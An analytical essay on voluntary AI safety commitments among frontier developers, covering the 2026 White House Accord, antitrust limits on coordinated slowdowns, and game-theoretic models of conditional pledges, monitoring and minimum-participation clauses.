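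Even the reporting duties led to a dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the March version experimental, maintained that it was keeping its promises, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### The White House Accord

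On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, and the other companies' chief executives signed for theirs. All the companies except xAI had also signed the Biden pledges.

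The Accord describes four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

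The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The agreement is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. It contains no testing period, risk threshold, deadline or penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies don't have to use the same auditor or testing method. They also don't promise to show the audit reports to the public or the government.

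The Accord's wording also varies in strength. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, noted that the document has no legal weight and that under it companies "should" put the four layers in place. But in the closing sentence, the signatories say they are "committed to doing this". Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

Reports disagree about what the companies promised on outside experts. Sanger (2026) wrote that they had committed to embedding such experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. The text quoted in The Tribune requires only an external auditor or evaluator, who might visit once a year. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* attributes the promise to embed evaluators to separate statements by Anthropic and OpenAI. That account fits the text better, so it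 is safest to assume the other four companies have made no such promise under the Accord.

### What the signatories had asked for

Some signatories had publicly asked for much more that month. In his essay on slowing AI development, Amodei favoured regulation because it would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). Altman welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", Tom's Hardware reported, but he didn't think OpenAI had to wait for one. Under the Accord, each company designs its own controls, and the signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

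Zuckerberg, who had reportedly lobbied against a standards body, called the Accord a "significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The terms were thus closer to what the more reluctant participants wanted. If the aim was to get all six companies to sign, this is unsurprising, because any of them could refuse and carry on as before.

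Amodei and Altman had argued for stronger rules, but neither had publicly said he would reject anything weaker. Because neither had set that red line, they lost little by signing a weaker agreement, and their earlier demands had put little pressure on the others.

Critics think the Accord is too weak to matter. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law", the Los Angeles Times reported. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said it lacked the specific guidelines on testing and transparency in Biden's version. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that his colleagues had known voluntary promises would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked that order.

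Supporters see a useful first step. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls it a "valuable building block", because companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes and outsiders can still examine those controls. Sacks said it was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Eastland observed that Trump's officials had previously distrusted outside evaluators, partly because the evaluators had ties to a movement that generally favours slowing AI development. The Accord gives companies some political cover to hire these evaluators.

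The critics have the better case on the Accord's text. Several signatories were already doing much of what it describes, so near-perfect compliance would not show that the Accord had changed much. But it could have more effect on companies that had no outside auditor. When the Associated Press asked the signatories what they were doing, OpenAI and Anthropic described work with independent evaluators, Google mentioned its own testing and collaboration with others, and Meta pointed to its updated standards and board governance. Nvidia and xAI didn't reply. If the Accord has any effect, it may be easiest to see at Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

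### The first deadlines

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December, and the White House then announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
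| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check. A company either has an auditor on 31 December or it doesn't, whereas people can argue for years about whether its controls are "robust". But the company still chooses the auditor and decides how much access the auditor gets. The promise about the board committee is also weaker than the others, since a company can miss the date and say truthfully that it had aimed to meet it.

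Ronald Mitchell's 1994 study of oil pollution suggests that companies are more likely to obey rules when inspectors can easily see whether they comply. Tanker crews often broke the limits on oil discharges at sea because violations were hard to detect. Nearly all owners, however, obeyed a rule requiring them to install expensive equipment that any inspector could see. Authorities could also keep ships without the equipment out of business. The Accord gives nobody similar power over a company without an auditor, and the White House didn't directly answer when the Associated Press asked how it would monitor the companies.

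As the Cato Institute points out, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. The agency would probably have to show that the company had deceived its customers. That would be easier if a company claimed to have an auditor and had none than if it had poor controls and called them robust. As with SB 53, this gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

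The Accord does not give the companies the right to inspect one another, though Trump said they were "really going to be policing each other". Other developers have not joined it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text is addressed to every company that trains or deploys frontier models, and that it is unclear whether the many companies that only deploy them will follow it. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, which remains open to new signatories. BetaKit reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce that call.

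### What competitors may not promise each other

The six companies could deepen the Accord by promising one another to test for 10 weeks before every release, but American competition law makes such a promise risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Competitors that jointly delay a product are restricting output, which is a classic cartel practice.

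An agreement that restricts competition may be unlawful even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price for contracts. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition was desirable.

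Four subscribers to AI services make a similar argument in a lawsuit they filed against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that much of the case concerns 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it. The subscribers will have to show that the companies reached an agreement, since several executives can publicly praise the same idea without making one.

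Public statements can cause legal trouble even without an enforceable agreement. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had described on a call with investors how Valassis would end a price war if its rival cooperated. The agency treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. An AI developer that publicly offers to hold back its next model if its competitors do the same could face a similar accusation.

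The risk depends heavily on what the developers agree to do.

| Action | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each developer chooses its own testing period | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers warn each other about attacks and accidents | Fairly low, if they keep to safety information |
| Developers write common safety tests | Moderate; courts usually weigh the benefits against the harms |
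| Developers all promise to wait 10 weeks before release | High, because this resembles a restriction of output |
| Five developers jointly punish a sixth for releasing early | High, because this may be an illegal boycott |
| Congress requires everyone to wait 10 weeks | Low, because the developers are obeying a law |

Competition law therefore interferes with enforcing the promise as well as with making it. F can decide alone to stop sending A its reports on new attacks, but if all five other developers agree to cut A off until it tests for longer, A could sue them.

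Companies need much more legal protection to coordinate a slowdown than to talk about safety, which explains some apparently conflicting statements. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows companies to share information about cybersecurity. But Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

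Existing laws offer only part of that protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research before condemning it, and companies that register can limit the damages they might owe. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, with outside review. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also recommends involving the government, and warns that a joint slowdown could create other legal problems, including claims that directors failed in their duties to shareholders.

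The Center for AI Safety thinks the regular meetings may be the most important part of the Accord, if they work as the waiver that Amodei wanted. Crowell & Moring sees the same clause as a possible antitrust problem. The firm's caution seems justified, because Trump's signature doesn't amend the Sherman Act or stop private lawsuits, though it may make his own officials less likely to sue. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that informal approval from government officials gave no immunity to oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices.

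Competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. If Congress set a 10-week testing period, the developers wouldn't need to promise each other anything, and A would have to comply whether or not it had signed the Accord.

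## Commitments that depend on what others do

Without a law that makes every developer wait, a developer can still make a *conditional commitment*, which binds it to do something if the others do it too, such as "we will test for 10 weeks if you do." A red line such as "we will never sign for less than 10 weeks" only tells the others what the speaker will refuse, while a conditional commitment also gives them a reason to test, because each developer benefits from its rivals' testing only if it tests too.

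### Why a promise needs a condition

Suppose A and F are the only two developers, and each decides whether to test its models fully or cut the tests short. Full testing subtracts 3 from the payoff of the developer that does it. It also makes accidents rarer, which adds 2 to each developer's payoff.

| | A tests fully | A cuts tests short |
|---|---|---|
| F tests fully | Each gains 1 | F loses 1, A gains 2 |
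| F cuts tests short | F gains 2, A loses 1 | Each gets 0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer is tempted to cut its tests short.

If F promises to test fully no matter what, and A believes it, A gains 2 by cutting its own tests short and only 1 by testing fully. A therefore cuts its tests short, and F loses 1. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unconditional commitment by one party can bring about mutual cooperation in this game. Suppose F instead binds itself to test fully if A does, and to cut its tests short if A doesn't. A then gains 1 by testing fully and 0 by cutting its tests short, so it tests fully.

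F needs a commitment device only for its promise to test fully if A does, because once A has tested fully, F would gain 2 by cutting its own tests short and only 1 by keeping its word. A has no reason to doubt the other half of the pledge, that F will cut its tests short if A does, because F will want to do that anyway.

A developer that cares a lot about safety has the opposite problem. Suppose F's own testing is worth 4 to F instead of 2. F would then test fully even if A didn't, and A, knowing this, would cut its tests short. To change A's mind, F would have to threaten to cut its own tests short too, which would hurt F and probably appal its researchers. Schelling described an even harder case, in which a party must bind itself both to cooperate when it would rather cheat and to retaliate when it would rather give in.

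### Four kinds of commitment

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) classifies commitments by whether one party can make them alone or several must consent, and by whether or not they depend on events or on what others do.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| One party commits alone | F announces that it will test for 10 weeks | F announces that it will test for 10 weeks if A does |
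| Several parties must consent | All six sign a contract to test for 10 weeks | All six sign a contract that lapses if anyone breaks it |

The easiest commitment for a party to make is an unconditional one it makes alone, often by doing something that is hard to reverse. This can work well when the others mainly want to coordinate, as when a large firm adopts a technical standard and smaller ones follow. Dafoe and colleagues think conditional commitments are much harder for one party to construct, probably because it has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Most conditional commitments in use may therefore be contracts.

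Separate conditional pledges can sometimes serve the same purpose as a contract. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states pledge to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. The pledge takes effect only when the participating states hold a majority of electoral votes (270), so a state can sign without worrying that it will give up its influence while the others keep theirs. By 2024, states with 209 votes had joined.

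### What conditional commitments can achieve

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea with a divorce. The spouses face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can act cooperatively or aggressively, and each can also hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only if the other side has hired a flexible lawyer too. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the two sides cooperate. Neither spouse gains by switching to a tough lawyer, because the other side's lawyer would then become aggressive as well.

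Their theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of actions. With a rich enough set of conditional commitments, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure when the other tried to hold its payoff down. This is true even if the players meet only once and either is free not to commit. The result extends to larger groups whose members can coordinate their response to a player that deviates.

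The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, not which are likely. Fair and unfair outcomes can both be equilibria. In the testing example, F could always test fully while A cuts its tests short half the time. A would then average 1.5 and F would get nothing, which is no worse for F than having no agreement. Both developers could also continue to cut their tests short. Kalai and colleagues compare the choice to an estate agent's office with an unlimited supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one, which people usually manage by talking first.

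Conditional pledges can also contradict each other. If two shops advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The theorem's remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the action it produces. The flexible lawyer, for example, decides based on who the other lawyer is.

Consumers may lose when competitors use conditional commitments well. If every shop promises to match its rivals' prices, none can win customers by cutting its own price, so all can charge what a monopolist would. A pledge by AI developers to slow down if their rivals do works in a similar way, which is one reason it may worry antitrust regulators.

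Zhu and colleagues designed a simpler procedure for software agents. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and then decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if every agent commits. This makes cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma without requiring any agent to reveal its complete strategy. It also gives every agent a veto, so in a larger group a single refusal leaves all of them acting independently.

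### How much to match

A conditional commitment doesn't have to be all or nothing. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models countries that choose how much to cut their own emissions and at what rate to match each other's cuts. Suppose F similarly promises $m$ extra weeks of testing for each week A adds, and each week has the costs and benefits in the table above. One more week from A then changes their positions by

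$$\text{A: } 2m-1, \qquad \text{F: } 2-m.$$

Both developers gain if the matching rate $m is between 0.5 and 2. At a rate of 1 they each gain 1, at 0.5 nearly all the benefit goes to F, and near 2 nearly all of it goes to A. The developers are now arguing about the matching rate instead of whether to test, and F could draw a red line at 0.6. Conditional commitments can prevent cheating, but they don't settle how the gains are divided.

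Conditional commitments also rely on enforcement. In the climate model, emissions return to their original level if both countries are free to abandon their matching pledges.

### Promises in small pieces

A red line works best when the other side can't release the speaker from it. In Schelling's account, a promise is a commitment *to* the other side, and a party needs to make one whenever an agreement leaves it some reason to cheat. He noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a company's legal privileges. It is a privilege because people might refuse to lend to a company they couldn't sue.

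When no court will enforce a promise, the parties can divide it into small pieces. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to keep the money, and the first may not give for fear of this. If they split the donations into a hundred payments of $10,000, neither has to risk more than $10,000 on the other's honesty.

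Suppose the payoffs in the testing example are spread evenly over ten model releases. F tests each model fully only if A has tested all of its own earlier models. If A cheats on one release, it gains an extra 0.1 but gives up 0.1 on every later release. F loses 0.1, instead of 1, before it can respond.

If both developers know which release is the last in the series, each expects the other to cheat on it, and that expectation can lead them to cheat on earlier releases too. Developers have some protection because they don't know which model will be the last one they have to cooperate on.

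Schelling also recommended practising on minor issues before negotiating a major one. The parties learn that they both value trust, and a history of successful deals makes it easier to propose another without looking too eager. AI developers could start by exchanging reports of new attacks, which carries fairly little antitrust risk, and negotiate testing periods later.

### Waiting for enough signatures

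A *minimum-participation clause* prevents an agreement from taking effect until enough parties have joined. The Paris climate agreement, for instance, needed at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's emissions. Such a clause protects early signatories from bearing the burden alone.

A commitment that depends on what others do can also enlarge the group that cooperates. In the earlier game with six developers, complying costs a developer 2.5b and is worth b to each of the six, and only a group of three is stable without enforcement. Suppose the standard takes effect only if a set number of developers join, and lapses if membership falls below that number.

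| Developers required | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5b | 3b | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5b | 4b | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5b | 5b | 2 |
| 6 | 3.5b | – | 1 |

If the clause requires all six developers to join, each chooses between 3.5b and nothing, so they all have reason to join. But A may doubt that the others would stick to the clause. If A refuses, the other five could each gain 2.5b by rewriting it and going ahead, and A would get 5b as an outsider. A should therefore refuse if it sees more than a 70 percent chance that the five will proceed and keep to the standard. To prevent this, the five would have to commit themselves to rejecting a deal they would all like, and F has the same difficulty with its red line.

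A high threshold also gives individual parties a lot of power. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required ratification by developed countries that accounted for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. In May 2004 the EU and Russia agreed on terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said Russia would move faster towards ratification. Russia ratified that November. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is an extreme case, because it requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list. Several of them have never ratified, so it is still not in force.

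### One number for everyone

The content of a commitment matters too. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three commitment formats in an experiment with 500 people in Munich. Players in groups of four decided how much to invest in a shared project. In the main version, each unit invested cost the investor 1 and gave every player a return, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the player. A player whose return was 0.4 would lose 0.6 by investing a unit alone but gain 0.6 if all four invested one.

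Before investing, players could choose to join a three-minute negotiation. In the first format, each player pledged an amount for itself, as governments do under the Paris agreement. In the second, they tried to agree unanimously on a tailored amount for each player, as governments attempted in the Kyoto talks. In the third, each proposed a single minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied. Some groups had to keep their commitments, while others were free to break them. The table gives average investment as a percentage of the level that would have been best for the group.

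| What players negotiated | With enforcement | Without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A separate pledge by each player | 45% | 34% |
| A tailored amount for each player | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 83% | 52% |

The single minimum did better without enforcement than the other two formats did with it, because it makes each player's contribution depend on what the others propose. A player who raises a separate pledge contributes more and gets nothing extra from the others. Under the single minimum, whoever has made the lowest proposal can raise everyone's contribution by raising it. A generous proposal is also safe, because nobody has to contribute more than they proposed.

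Tailored amounts failed for a different reason: only 43 percent of the negotiations produced an agreement, though groups that agreed committed to 87 percent of the best level on average. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players identical costs and benefits, tailored amounts did as well as the single minimum, at 58 and 57 percent. Most of the single minimum's advantage in the main experiment thus seems to come from avoiding an argument about who should do how much.

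Enforcement still made a large difference. Without it, players who negotiated a single minimum committed on average to 78 percent of the best level but invested only 52 percent. Even so, they invested much more than the standard theory predicts, since a purely selfish player would invest nothing.

Under the White House Accord, each company designs its own controls, so the accord most resembles a set of separate pledges. Pachocki's proposal for common limits on AI models is closer to a single minimum, but the companies would first have to agree on a measure that treats them alike.

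The lowest-proposal rule would also work less well for the six developers than it did for the players in Munich, nearly all of whom stood to gain from a high common minimum. If each developer proposed its favourite testing period, the rule would select A's 4 weeks, which F thinks is barely better than nothing. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge this problem for a treaty with 192 countries and suggest starting with a smaller club. If C, D, E and F formed such a club, their lowest favourite would be 6 weeks.

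Another climate experiment found more mixed results for unconditional offers. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* divided players into high and low emitters. Early unconditional cooperation by the high emitters was important for meeting the group's target efficiently. But players of each type tended to demand more as the other type conceded more, and committing in advance through side deals did not necessarily promote cooperation.

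### When everybody waits

If developers F and A each promise only to copy the other, they keep their promises whether both test fully or both do nothing. A larger group can get stuck more easily, but all its members can still end up testing. Suppose F will test for 10 weeks whatever happens, E will do so once one other developer does, D once two do, C once three do, B once four do, and A once all five others do. F starts, E follows, and the others join in turn until all six are testing.

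If F also wants one other developer to start first, nobody moves, even though the other five pledges haven't changed and all six would be satisfied if they moved together. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter made a similar point about riots, showing that two crowds with nearly identical members can behave completely differently.

The developers could solve this by making their pledges depend on each other's signatures instead of each other's actions, so that everyone's obligation begins on the same day. The electoral compact works this way, and the flexible lawyers follow the same principle.

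### Conditions that nobody can check

A condition must also be clear enough for people to know when it has been met. "We will slow down if our rivals do" leaves open which rivals matter, what counts as slowing down and how long it has to last. Schelling's advice to tie a threat to something visible applies to promises too. For example, someone who buys votes in a secret ballot can't see how people voted, so they may have to promise payment only if the candidate wins. For developers, the number of days that outside testers spent with a model is easier to check than how carefully anyone tested it.

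Even a clear condition needs a reliable monitor. Suppose F will test fully unless a monitor reports that A has cut its tests short. Let $d$ be the chance that the monitor catches A cheating, and $e$ the chance that it wrongly accuses A of cheating. With the payoffs above, A gets $1-2e$ on average by testing fully and $2(1-d)$ by cheating, so it tests fully only if

$$d-e \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A monitor that catches 80 percent of violations but accuses 40 percent of honest developers would fail this test. A would get 0.4 by cheating and 0.2 by complying. False accusations matter because they punish A even when it complies. They are probably more common when the condition depends on judgement, such as whether a rival's safeguards are "adequate".

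### OpenAI's way out

A condition can also give a party an excuse to weaken its commitment. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

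The clause gives rivals less reason to be careful than F's threat to cut its tests short if A does, because it permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards but doesn't commit it to doing so. Any developer can also trigger the clause, so A has little control over what OpenAI does. Even if A tests thoroughly, OpenAI may lower its safeguards because some seventh company releases a dangerous model. As the number of developers grows, a company looking for an excuse will find one more easily.

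OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival limits the damage less than it seems. A company that normally tests for 10 weeks could cut testing to 3 and still be more protective than a rival that tests for 2. The requirement to consider overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Public acknowledgement may be the most useful safeguard, since it lets outsiders ask which rival prompted the reduction and whether it was proportionate.

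A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's restrictions on it may inconvenience customers without preventing much harm. A narrower clause could allow for this while covering only the capability that a rival has released, requiring an outside body to confirm the facts, and automatically restoring the original safeguards when the rival improves its own. Anthropic had a similar clause in 2025, before it withdrew its general promise to pause.

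### Amodei's three steps

The leading developers complained about competitive pressure in July 2026. That complaint is a good reason to make conditional pledges, but each company would have to specify which rivals must slow down, by how much and from when.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

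1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too.

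This order makes sense because the second step needs a way to verify compliance. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better with permanent evaluators. But if the evaluators inside A report only to A's management, F can't tell whether A has met the condition. If they can also report to F, both companies will worry about trade secrets. A public statement of whether a company followed an agreed rule might be enough, and it would reveal much less.

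Altman's quick reply is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would match a more demanding step. Hosting evaluators probably costs a company far less than delaying a model, and customers and regulators may reward it for doing so, so the companies may not face a prisoner's dilemma over this kind of step. In the game with six developers, someone has to move first, and Anthropic could do so because it had to give up fairly little.

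There is less evidence about what has happened since. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic was already giving this access on the day of the essay. Anthropic and OpenAI also described work with independent evaluators after signing the White House Accord, but that work need not involve a permanent team. To judge how much the arrangement is worth, outsiders would need to know who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they can see, and whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

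Amodei's second step is much harder to trigger. The companies would have to define a rate of progress before they could limit it, and he acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. They may not agree on what slowing down means. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the essay, saying "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that kept improving its models in private would satisfy Musk's version but not Amodei's. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly concludes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan.

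ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. This order is close to Schelling's advice to begin with minor bargains. Governments may learn little about the hardest agreement from the easiest, though, because each already has strong reasons of its own to ban AI-assisted biological weapons.

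Anthropic could make a more precise offer by promising to extend the delay of its training run beyond January for as long as OpenAI and Google hold back their own next models, and to resume if either of them starts. The others would then know who has to do what, and by when. But Anthropic would need some way to detect a secret training run, and regulators might treat the offer as an invitation to collude.
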